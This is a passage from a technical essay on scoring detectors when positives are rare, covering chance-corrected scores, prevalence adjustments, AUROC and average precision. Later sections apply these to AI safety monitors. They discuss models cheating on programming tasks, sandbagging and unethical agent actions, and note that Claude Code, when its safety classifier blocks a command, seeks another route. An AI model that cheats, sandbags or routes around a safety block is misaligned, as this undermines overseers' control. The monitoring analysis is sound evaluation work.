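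Baldwin and Kain's model shows how that can happen. They represented an area of heavy rain as a circle and the forecast as another circle, slightly out of place. Enlarging the forecast circle beyond the true size raised the threat score, because the extra hits raised the score more than the extra false alarms lowered it. The forecaster in this example has skill but slightly misplaces the rain. Gandin and Murphy's definition concerns forecasters with no skill, so a score can satisfy it and still fail Marzban's test. If a metric is described as equitable, a reader can conclude only that a constant answer gains nothing from it.

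### Why scores collapse as events get rarer

Many of these scores shrink towards zero as the events being forecast become more extreme. Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), illustrate this with six years of a Met Office weather model's rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They counted an event whenever six-hour rainfall passed a threshold, then raised the threshold. Both the TPR and the false positive rate fell towards zero, while the odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), rose towards infinity.

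This happens because hits usually become rare faster than events do. A model may often be right that it will rain but seldom pick the correct six hours for a downpour. As the TPR falls to zero, so does Peirce's score, and by then correcting for chance makes little difference. In Baldwin and Kain's model, when rain covers 3% of the area, Peirce's score is almost identical to the TPR, and the equitable threat score is almost identical to the plain threat score.

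For small π, the share of all cases that are hits typically behaves like kπᵇ, where k and b are constants and b is at least 1. The TPR is that share divided by π, or kπᵇ⁻¹, so it falls as π shrinks unless b is 1. For random forecasts that flag as many cases as there are events, b is 2, because the forecast and the event coincide only by chance.

Ferro and Stephenson's extremal dependence index (EDI) measures how fast the hits disappear. With H for the TPR and F for the false positive rate, it is:

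EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

As events get rarer it approaches 2/b − 1, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 if the TPR holds steady. At Eskdalemuir the limit was near two-thirds, so b is about 1.2, and each tenfold drop in the frequency of the event cuts the TPR by a little over a third. A symmetric version, SEDI, gives the same value when positives and negatives swap places:

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

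The screening model gets an EDI of 0.86 and a SEDI of 0.89. Ferro and Stephenson insist that evaluators first adjust the decision threshold until the system flags as many cases as there are positives. The screening model flags 575 cases for 100 positives, so strictly, nobody should quote these values.

This precaution is essential for EDI because EDI equals 1 whenever a system flags every positive and leaves at least one negative unflagged. Suppose a system flags all the screening cases except one chosen at random. The case left out has a 99% chance of being negative. If it is, the system gets a perfect EDI despite 9,899 false alarms. SEDI is undefined for the same table because it requires all four counts to be above zero.

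### The dispute over which score is right

Researchers still disagree about which of these scores to use, and a second detector for the screening data shows why the choice matters. It is stricter than the screening model, so it finds four fewer positives but raises 396 fewer false alarms.

| | Screening model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 76 |
| False positives | 495 | 99 |
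| Precision | 0.139 | 0.434 |
| Peirce's score (J) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Kappa | 0.224 | 0.547 |
| MCC | 0.321 | 0.569 |

The two models have equal Peirce scores, because at a prevalence of 1% each hit raises the score as much as 99 false alarms lower it. The stricter model scores far higher on kappa and MCC.

**Peirce's score.** Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's score is the only adequate one in the forecasting literature for rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for chance, which rules out accuracy and F1. They also require it to judge forecasts against events, not the reverse. They compare a forecaster to a detective who lists what a shopper buys. If the list and the basket differ, the mistake is in the list. Precision is the share of forecast events that occurred, which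 judges events against forecasts, so they reject every score that contains it. That excludes Doolittle's measure and, by the same reasoning, MCC.

Finally, they want misses to count for more than false alarms. They compare two forecasts that both have an accuracy of 98.8% and a kappa of 0.619. Forecast A has one miss and five false alarms, and forecast B has five misses and one false alarm. Peirce's score is 0.823 for A but 0.498 for B. The published scores imply that each forecast had five hits, so there were six events for A and ten for B. This weakens the example, because the two forecasts were not for the same weather.

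The choice of score can change how a real forecasting system is set. Ebert and Milne discuss a method that predicts an avalanche if at least k of the most similar past days had one. On Swiss data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 2 and kappa at k = 3. On Scottish data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 3 and kappa at k = 5. Lower values of k produce more warnings, and Ebert and Milne accept that Peirce's score encourages more overforecasting than kappa does. At least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false at every setting.

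Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) make the strongest objection to these scores in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. Forecasters get their best expected Peirce score by warning whenever the probability of the event is above its base rate. If the base rate is below 1%, they should warn at a probability of 1%, even if the false alarms destroy public trust. A 1% threshold gives a miss 99 times the weight of a false alarm. Misses may well be worse, but this ratio comes only from the number of cases in each class, not from the harm either error does. Taggart and colleagues would have the warning service decide in advance how to weigh the two errors. A constant answer does not automatically get zero on a score that uses those weights, so evaluators have to score it separately. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) presents a score they can use to compare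 a warning service with one that always issues "Nil".

**MCC.** The bioinformatics researchers Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have argued since 2020 that MCC should be the standard score for two-class problems, because it is high only if a system does well on all four counts. The link with Doolittle supports their argument, because MCC squared is Peirce's score times Clayton's, and neither can exceed 1. An MCC of 0.9 therefore requires both scores to be at least 0.81, which requires TPR, TNR and precision to be at least 0.81 too. Balanced accuracy gives no such guarantee, since the screening model has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and a precision of 0.139.

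A low MCC can come from a weak detector or from a good one working on a rare class, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. The screening model's MCC is 0.32, but with the same TPR and TNR on a set that was half positive, it would be 0.76.

**Balanced accuracy.** Opitz compares metrics by their properties. One is that a correct answer never lowers the score and a wrong one never raises it. Another is that the score stays the same when one class becomes more common, as long as the system's error rates within each class don't change. Macro recall, which for two classes is balanced accuracy, has all five of the properties he lists. Macro precision and macro F1 lack the property about class frequency, and accuracy has only the one about correct and wrong answers.

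This is a good reason to use balanced accuracy for comparing systems across datasets. It is less persuasive for someone running one detector on one population, where the rarity of positives determines how many alarms are false. Opitz himself says a perfect metric can't exist, because reducing a confusion matrix to one number always loses information.

Hogan and colleagues make the same point by noting that once the numbers of positives and negatives are fixed, two counts in the table can still vary independently, so a full description takes two numbers. They recommend reporting a measure of skill together with the frequency bias, which is the number of cases flagged divided by the number of positives. The bias is 5.75 for the screening model and 1.75 for the stricter one, so it distinguishes two models with the same Peirce score.

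## Checking the class mix behind a score

The prevalence π, the TPR and the TNR determine the whole confusion matrix for a given number of cases. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) uses this to rewrite the standard metrics in terms of those three quantities. A reader who knows a detector's TPR and TNR can therefore work out what it would score on data with a different share of positives.

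### Accuracy, precision and F1 as functions of prevalence

As a share of all cases, the true positives are π × TPR and the false positives are (1 − π)(1 − TNR). Accuracy, as before, is the weighted average π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR. The other two metrics are:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)]

F1 = 2π × TPR / [π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)]

Baygin and colleagues took a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90 and lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. The last column, added here for comparison, is the accuracy of the always-negative rule.

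| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.296 | 0.432 | 0.895 | 0.950 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.900 | 0.999 |

In every row, the detector finds 80% of the positives and raises false alarms on 10% of the negatives. Among 10,000 cases at 50% prevalence, it finds 4,000 of the 5,000 positives and raises 500 false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, it finds 8 of the 10 positives but raises 999 false alarms on the 9,990 negatives, so only 8 of its 1,007 alarms are correct.

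As negatives make up more of the data, precision falls sharply while accuracy rises towards the TNR. Someone who tracked only accuracy would think the detector had improved slightly. By 10% prevalence, the detector is already less accurate than a system that never flags anything.

### Restating precision for rare cases

Test sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, since a test with only a handful of positives can't measure TPR well. The TPR and TNR from a balanced test may still hold where positives are rare, but its precision will not. The easiest way to convert precision is to write it as odds, the number of correct alarms per false alarm:

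precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / (1 − TNR)]

The second factor is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a positive case than a negative one. For the detector in the table, it is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. On a balanced set, the first factor is 1, so there are 8 correct alarms for every false one and the precision is 8/9, or 0.889. At a prevalence of 1%, the first factor is 1/99, so there are 8 correct alarms for every 99 false ones and the precision is 8/107, or 0.075.

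This also works when a publication gives precision but not the two rates. A precision of 0.95 on a balanced set means a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. At 1% prevalence, the same detector's precision would be 19/118, or 0.16, and at 0.1% it would be 0.02. For half of its alarms to be correct at 1% prevalence, the detector would need a precision of 0.99 on the balanced set.

Small balanced tests cannot establish a figure like that. With 100 negatives, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 1%, and even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. An evaluator therefore needs many negatives to learn how a detector will behave on rare cases.

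Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results from a test like this. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, and a classifier blocks the commands it judges dangerous. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 commands from its employees' real work and misses on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

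Anthropic does not give the share of commands that are dangerous, so the precisions below are for three assumed values.

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.677 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.172 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The second stage lowers TPR by about ten percentage points and multiplies precision by between 7 and 19. The small number of dangerous actions makes the miss rate uncertain, but this has little effect on precision. If the true miss rate were 10% or 30% instead of 17%, precision at 0.1% prevalence would still be between 0.15 and 0.18. Doubling the false positive rate would nearly halve precision.

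A precision of 0.17 may be acceptable here. According to Anthropic, a wrongly blocked command usually leads to one retry, because the assistant receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the job. The same precision would be a serious problem if an investigator visited someone's home after every alarm.

### When the two rates change as well

All these conversions assume that TPR and TNR stay the same when prevalence changes. Medical researchers have found that they often don't, because a population with more disease also tends to have a different mix of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in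 prevalence.

Differences between groups of patients can be much larger. An exercise test for coronary artery disease had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in people with high blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, the precision would be 0.30 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. A restated precision is therefore a projection, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones. If the positives in a test set are mostly obvious, the measured TPR will be too high for subtler ones, and adjusting for prevalence won't correct it.

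### Recovering an unreported prevalence

Sometimes a publication gives accuracy, TPR and TNR but leaves out the class mix. Baygin and colleagues rearrange the accuracy formula to recover it:

π = (accuracy − TNR) / (TPR − TNR)

The screening model has an accuracy of 0.9485, a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, which gives a prevalence of −0.0015 / −0.15, or 1%. If its developers had rounded accuracy to 0.949, the estimate would have been 0.67%, and any prevalence from 0.33% to 1% would fit the rounded figure. Baygin and colleagues therefore treat every published number as a range. When TPR and TNR are close together, even a small rounding error makes the estimate useless.

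The same formula can expose a mistake. Accuracy is a weighted average of TPR and TNR, so it must lie between them. If it doesn't, the three numbers can't all come from one confusion matrix.

### Comparing AI models that misbehave at different rates

Reasoning models are AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read this reasoning and judge whether the first model has misbehaved, for example by cheating on a programming task. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues wanted to compare how well a monitor can do this for different models. They call this property "monitorability".

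Some models misbehave more often than others, so the prevalence of the positive class, misbehaviour, varies by model. Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.99 on two models, one of which misbehaves in half of its runs and the other in 5%. Accuracy is 0.795 for the first model and 0.971 for the second, while F1 is 0.745 for the first and 0.670 for the second. The monitor performs equally well on both, but the better-behaved model looks easier to monitor by accuracy and harder by F1.

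Guan and colleagues rejected both metrics for this reason, and they use two cases to show the problem with F1. In one, a monitor flags every run. If a model misbehaves in 90% of its runs, this monitor gets an F1 of 0.947 (by the always-positive formula) although its TNR is 0.

In the other case, the F1 of a very good monitor, with a TPR and TNR of 0.99, falls as misbehaviour gets rarer. Yong's 2026 blog post *CoT monitorability* works through this case with five imaginary models. The figures below are recalculated from the formulas, and the last column shows the metric that Guan and colleagues chose instead of F1.

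| Share of runs with misbehaviour | Precision | F1 | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 20% | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| 5% | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.980 |

Yong gives the F1 in the bottom row as 0.33, which is wrong. Yong probably left out the 2 in the numerator of the F1 formula, since doing so gives exactly that number. The argument still holds with the correct value, but F1 falls only about half as much as the post suggests.

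The product TPR × TNR is called g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. It has no prevalence term. A constant monitor always has one rate equal to 0, so its g-mean² is 0, while its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Guan and colleagues squared the geometric mean to penalize failures more heavily. They also found the result easier to interpret, because their monitors often have a TNR close to 1, which makes g-mean² close to the TPR. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which uses the metric to study whether models disclose biases in their answers, TNR was also at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in score came mostly from TPR.

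Like balanced accuracy, g-mean² is suited to comparing models but doesn't show how many alarms are false. At 1% prevalence, half of this excellent monitor's alarms are false. Li argues that precision is only an interpretation of the results, not a property of the model or test. That is fair as a description, but an operator still has to plan for the number of false alarms.

### What g-mean² leaves out

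Very different monitors can have the same g-mean². *CoT monitorability* compares a monitor that has a TPR of 0.64 and a TNR of 1.0 with one that has 0.8 for both, and both score 0.64. Among 10,000 runs with 100 cases of misbehaviour, the first monitor catches 64 cases and raises no false alarms. The second catches 80 but raises 1,980 false alarms, so its precision is only 0.04. The choice between them depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how many alarms people can check, which g-mean² doesn't measure.

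A monitor can also have a high g-mean² when most of its alarms are false. If misbehaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, the monitor with true-positive and true-negative rates of 0.99 still scores 0.980, but only 9% of its alarms are correct. The two screening detectors compared earlier have nearly the same g-mean², 0.760 and 0.752, although the stricter one has about three times the precision.

G-mean² can also rank random guessing above an informative monitor. A monitor that flags a share p of runs at random has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p, so its g-mean² is p(1 − p). This is 0 for either constant answer and reaches a maximum of 0.25 when the monitor flags half the runs. Because these uninformative monitors get different scores, g-mean² is not equitable in Gandin and Murphy's sense. Guan and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random monitor, but a monitor can score lower and still be informative.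 A cautious monitor with a TPR of 0.20 and a TNR of 0.99 scores only 0.198, yet it is 20 times as likely to flag a run with misbehaviour as one without.

Publishing both the miss rate and the false alarm rate avoids most of this and lets a reader calculate the precision at any prevalence. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports both for each monitor it tests. The two rates have a correlation of −0.54 across monitors, so monitors that miss less tend to raise more false alarms. Asking monitors to provide evidence for their judgments sharply increased false alarms when the run contained easily quoted text about misbehaviour.

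However, the false alarm rate has to be measured on suitable cases. Guan and colleagues found that low TNRs were the main reason for middling scores in most of their tests of misbehaviour, but they had not calibrated the monitors on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms. Other researchers often set a monitor's threshold for a chosen false positive rate on ordinary traffic and then report its TPR. Those two rates are more useful to someone who plans to use the monitor.

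### Scoring a monitor without labels for each run

In some of the tests, nobody can tell which individual runs are positive. Guan and colleagues add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. A model that answers D might have chosen it anyway, so the researchers run each question many times both with and without the hint, and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer.

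In their example, a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it gives the hinted answer 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it gives that answer 85% of the time. The difference, 0.60, is the total effect. At least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers must therefore be due to the hint. The true share is 94%, but an observer who sees only the answers can't know that. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets a TPR of 1. If it flags fewer, its TPR is its flag rate divided by 0.71.

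The TNR also has two parts, one for runs without the hint and one for runs where the model saw the hint and gave another answer. Guan and colleagues multiply the adjusted TPR by the geometric mean of these two TNRs. If they pooled all negatives, a monitor could get a high TNR from the runs without the hint, which are usually easier, while failing on the runs with it.

This method is far too lenient when the effect is small. Suppose a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 40% to 42%. The minimum share of those answers due to the hint is 0.02 / 0.42, or one in 21. A monitor that flags one run in 21 at random would average a perfect TPR and a TNR of 20/21, for a g-mean² of 0.95. Even in the four-option example, flagging runs by coin toss scores (0.5 / 0.71) × 0.5, or 0.35, so 0.25 is too low a baseline for these tests.

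Chance can also push the score the other way. With 30 runs in each condition, a hint that does nothing will still seem to have a positive effect on nearly half of all questions. A good monitor correctly flags none of those runs, yet gets a TPR of 0. The original paper kept every question with a positive measured effect, so its averages included these cases.

In April 2026 the team released some of its tests with a stricter filter. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a question now counts only if its measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Choosing and scoring questions on the same runs would favour those where luck had exaggerated the effect, so the researchers use a random 60% of the runs to choose questions and the remaining 40% to score them. The scoring runs must also show a positive effect.

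The team also withholds a result from a hint-type test if fewer than 10% of the questions show a positive effect, and from any other test if there are fewer than three positive cases.

The new filter changed one published finding. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly, g-mean² had seemed to drop late in a training run. But too few questions passed the filter from about step 600 onward, so Guan and colleagues now treat the later scores as unreliable. They had been measuring TPR largely on questions where the model was not sandbagging.

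The filter also removes most of the questions where the hint has a tiny effect. It selects questions using 18 runs per condition, so if the model gave the hinted answer in 7 runs without the hint, it must do so in at least 13 with it. With those counts, a monitor would have to flag 46% of the hinted answers for a perfect TPR. But the score comes from the other 12 runs per condition, where any positive effect is enough. If those runs showed 5 hinted answers without the hint and 6 with it, the monitor would have to flag only about 17%.

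Other tests have no usable negatives. Guan and colleagues include mathematics problems for which every known solution uses one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to find one of these in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A wrong answer might still use the right theorem, so it can't count as a negative. They therefore set TNR to 1, which makes g-mean² equal to TPR and would give an always-positive monitor a perfect score. To guard against this, they use a separate set of handmade negatives. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar convention in its hint tests, where a condition with no negatives gets a TNR of 1 and the result depends on the other condition.

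### Precision at a stated base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark published in June, states the prevalence it assumes. It contains pairs of lists of an AI agent's actions. In each pair, one list is ethical and the other ends in an unethical action. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts which kind of list it is reading. The main results are F1 scores on balanced data. The paper also reports Precision@π, calculated from the precision formula above using the measured TPR and TNR and an assumed prevalence of 8%.

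The table gives their results for seven language models. The last column uses the odds formula to restate the precision at 1%, and the bottom row is the always-positive rule.

| Monitor | F1, balanced | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.139 | 0.349 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.308 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.268 | 0.892 | 0.49 |
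| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.445 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 0.445 | 0.828 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.878 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.896 | 0.50 |
| Always positive | 0.667 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.01 |

Gemma3-27B has the best F1 of the seven models but the worst precision, at 0.349 when 8% of lists are unethical. That precision implies a false positive rate of about 14%, at which 86% of its alarms would still be correct on balanced data. Among 10,000 lists of which 800 were unethical, it would catch about 690 and raise nearly 1,300 false alarms. GPT-5.4 would catch about 550 and, on these results, raise no false alarms. Gemma3-27B would still rank above GPT-5.4 on g-mean², with about 0.74 against 0.69.

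Three of the seven models have an F1 below the always-positive rule's 0.667, but they are still informative: they raise few alarms, and more than 80% of those alarms would be correct at a prevalence of 8%. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, gets exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas of the benchmark, which strongly suggests that it gives the same answer every time.

The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical lists and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% rate. None of the seven monitors qualifies. GPT-5-mini meets both conditions in two of the five subject areas, but it also generated the lists, so the researchers exclude it from their ranking.

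The 8% is a rough stand-in for how often AI systems misbehave. It is an estimate of how often people send them malicious requests, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is a different thing. If misbehaviour occurred in 1% of cases, only GPT-5.4 would have a precision clearly above one half.

Its perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms in the test, so the formula gives a precision of 1 at any prevalence. But even if the test contained 1,000 ethical lists, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Precision would then be 0.95 at a prevalence of 8%, but only 0.19 at 0.1%.

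## Checking ranking and probability scores

Most detectors give each case a number, such as a probability, and flag the case if the number reaches a decision threshold. The metrics covered so far evaluate the flags at one threshold. Other metrics evaluate the numbers, by how well they rank the cases or how close they are to the actual outcomes. For these metrics, the constant classifier is one that gives every case the same number.

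### AUROC and average precision

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and average precision (AP) summarizes it. Recall rises in steps as the threshold falls, and AP weights the precision at each step by the size of the rise:

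AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ

Here Rₘ and Pₘ are the recall and precision at the m-th threshold, and R₀ is 0. Suppose a detector ranks five cases, from highest score to lowest, as positive, negative, negative, positive, negative. The two positives and three negatives form six positive-negative pairs. The first positive outranks all three negatives and the second outranks one, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.667. Precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/4 at the second. Recall rises by 1/2 at each, so AP is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/4, or 0.75.

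If every case has the same score, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence π. A threshold flags either every case or none, so recall jumps from 0 to 1 at a precision of π, and AP is π.

Random scores also average an AUROC of 0.5, but their AP averages more than π. With one positive and one negative, π is 0.5, and the two possible orders have APs of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The gap is small in larger samples. Baygin and colleagues found an average AP of 0.011 for random rankings of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, where π is 0.01.

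Some software calculates the area under the precision-recall curve by joining its points with straight lines, which can greatly overstate the area. If the curve starts at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, a constant score gets an area of (1 + π) / 2, which is 0.505 when the prevalence π is 1%. In a test by Baygin and colleagues, rounding a detector's scores to seven distinct values gave an AP of 0.230 but a straight-line area of 0.412.

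### Average precision when positives are common

A constant score has an AP of π, so AP can look excellent on data that are mostly positive. The table shows the formula applied to the screening model's yes-or-no answers, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, and with the model's TPR fixed at 0.80 and its TNR at 0.95.

| Prevalence | AUROC, screening model | AP, screening model | AP, constant score |
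|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.875 | 0.113 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.532 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.875 | 0.974 | 0.900 |

(For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the same as balanced accuracy.)

When 90% of cases are positive, even a very weak detector gets a high average precision (AP). One that flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives has an AUROC of 0.55 and an AP of 0.909. As with F1, treating the common class as positive inflates AP. On the screening data, a classifier that gives every case the same score would then have an AP of 0.99.

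### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

The screening model's AUROC of 0.875 sounds good, yet 86% of its alarms are false. Much better detectors have the same problem. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier they call "excellent". Its scores follow a bell curve centred on 3 for positives and on 0 for negatives, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.983. On 10,000 cases with 100 positives, it would on average perform as follows:

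| Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 153 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 424 | 0.17 |
| 95 | 868 | 0.10 |

To find 90 of the 100 positives, an operator must accept five false alarms out of every six. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, while the operator faces 99 negatives for every positive.

Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes. Their data had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and a precision-recall area of 0.106. The two metrics therefore rank these programs in opposite order, although both precision-recall areas are above the 0.008 expected from a constant score.

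### The claim that AUROC saturates

In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) makes the stronger claim that AUROC rises towards 1 as events get rarer, until it can no longer separate models that differ in how well they detect extreme risks. In his simulations, as prevalence fell from 1% to one in a million, AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.999 for a moderately good model and from 0.996 to 1.000 for a strong one.

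Rarity alone cannot raise the expected AUROC, which depends on how positives and negatives score and not on how many there are of each. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers 1,000 times at each of three class mixes, from equal numbers to 1 positive per 99 negatives. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at every mix. If the AUROC of Nikolopoulos's moderate model really rose to 0.999, its scores must have separated the classes better as events got rarer. His rarest samples could contain as few as 20 positives, which makes AUROC noisy, but noise wouldn't produce the steady rise he reports.

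A weaker version of his claim is true. Suppose two detectors both find 90% of positives, one with a false positive rate of 1% and the other with 0.1%. Their AUROCs, computed from their yes-or-no answers, are 0.945 and 0.950. At a prevalence of 0.1%, their precisions are 0.08 and 0.47. The AUROCs are just as close at 50% prevalence, but the difference between the detectors matters more when positives are rare.

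Nikolopoulos proposes another metric, TPR / (α × FPR + 1 − α), where FPR is the false positive rate and α sets how heavily false alarms count. The always-positive rule scores 1 for any α. With α at 0.1, one of the values he tests, the screening model scores 0.88 and a perfect detector scores 1.11, so flagging everything scores higher than a useful model.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

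Many researchers believe that precision-recall curves suit imbalanced data better than ROC curves do. Saito and Rehmsmeier supported this with two simulated classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. One placed more positives at the very top of its ranking and had a larger area under its precision-recall curve. On 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the other raised 1,600 false alarms by the time it had found half of the positives. They also found that, of 33 genetics studies with large imbalanced datasets, 22 used ROC curves and only four used precision-recall curves.

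Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve does show the difference, at its left-hand end, where false positive rates are low. They measure only the area up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area separates two such classifiers and still doesn't vary with the class mix. But a very rare class needs a much lower limit. Among the 9,900 negatives in the screening data, a 10% rate means 990 false alarms for at most 100 hits.

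They also show that no simple adjustment removes the effect of class mix from the precision-recall area. They tried subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling so that the baseline became 0 and a perfect score 1. An example from Baygin and colleagues, who repeated each negative score 99 times to lower prevalence from 50% to 1%, shows why the third fails. AUROC stayed at 0.866 while AP fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The rescaled score, (AP − π) / (1 − π), where π is the prevalence, falls from 0.768 to 0.347, although the detector is the same. A constant answer gets a rescaled score of 0, but rescaled scores still can't be compared across datasets.

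McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief altogether. (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates.) They prove that the two areas can be written in nearly the same way. Take each positive case's score in turn as the threshold, find the false positive rate there, and average over the positives:

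AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

AP differs from AUROC mainly because it divides by the share of cases flagged. At a high threshold a detector flags few cases, so each false alarm there lowers AP more. Suppose five cases, ranked from highest score to lowest, are negative, positive, negative, positive, negative. AUROC and AP are both 0.5. Swapping the first two cases or the third and fourth corrects one mistake, and either swap raises AUROC to 0.667. But the first swap raises AP to 0.75, and the second only to 0.583.

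McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the class is. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms matter most, for example when a laboratory must choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend AUROC when misses matter most or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common, because those groups supply most of the high scores. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to a ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the bias tended to grow with the difference in prevalence between groups, though results were mixed where the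 prevalences were similar.

Published support for the belief is weak. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Their theorems are sound, but rarity often determines which mistakes are serious. If people must check every alarm and positives are 1% of cases, a false positive rate of 5% produces about five false alarms per positive case. The top of the ranking then matters most, so AP is the more useful summary. McDermott and colleagues are also mainly concerned with choosing between models, where it makes no difference if all the scores look high, but this matters a great deal to someone reading a single reported AUROC of 0.98.

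Li defends AUROC on different grounds, arguing that it ranks models most consistently when prevalence changes. Li made 156 versions of a dataset on reoffending, with prevalences from about 8% to 83%, and ranked five trained models and a random guesser on each. The trained models' ranks had variances of 0.11 to 0.42 under AUROC and 1.26 to 2.21 under F1.

Consistency is a weak reason to prefer a metric, since a metric can rank models consistently without measuring how good they are. In Li's results, accuracy had the second-lowest average variance for the trained models, ahead of MCC, even though it rewards a constant answer most on rare classes. The comparison also favours AUROC because Li calculated the other metrics at a fixed threshold of 0.5. At 8% prevalence, the models' TPR at that threshold had fallen almost to 0. Li didn't test lower prevalences, so the study doesn't cover classes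 as rare as 1%.

### Probability forecasts and constant answers

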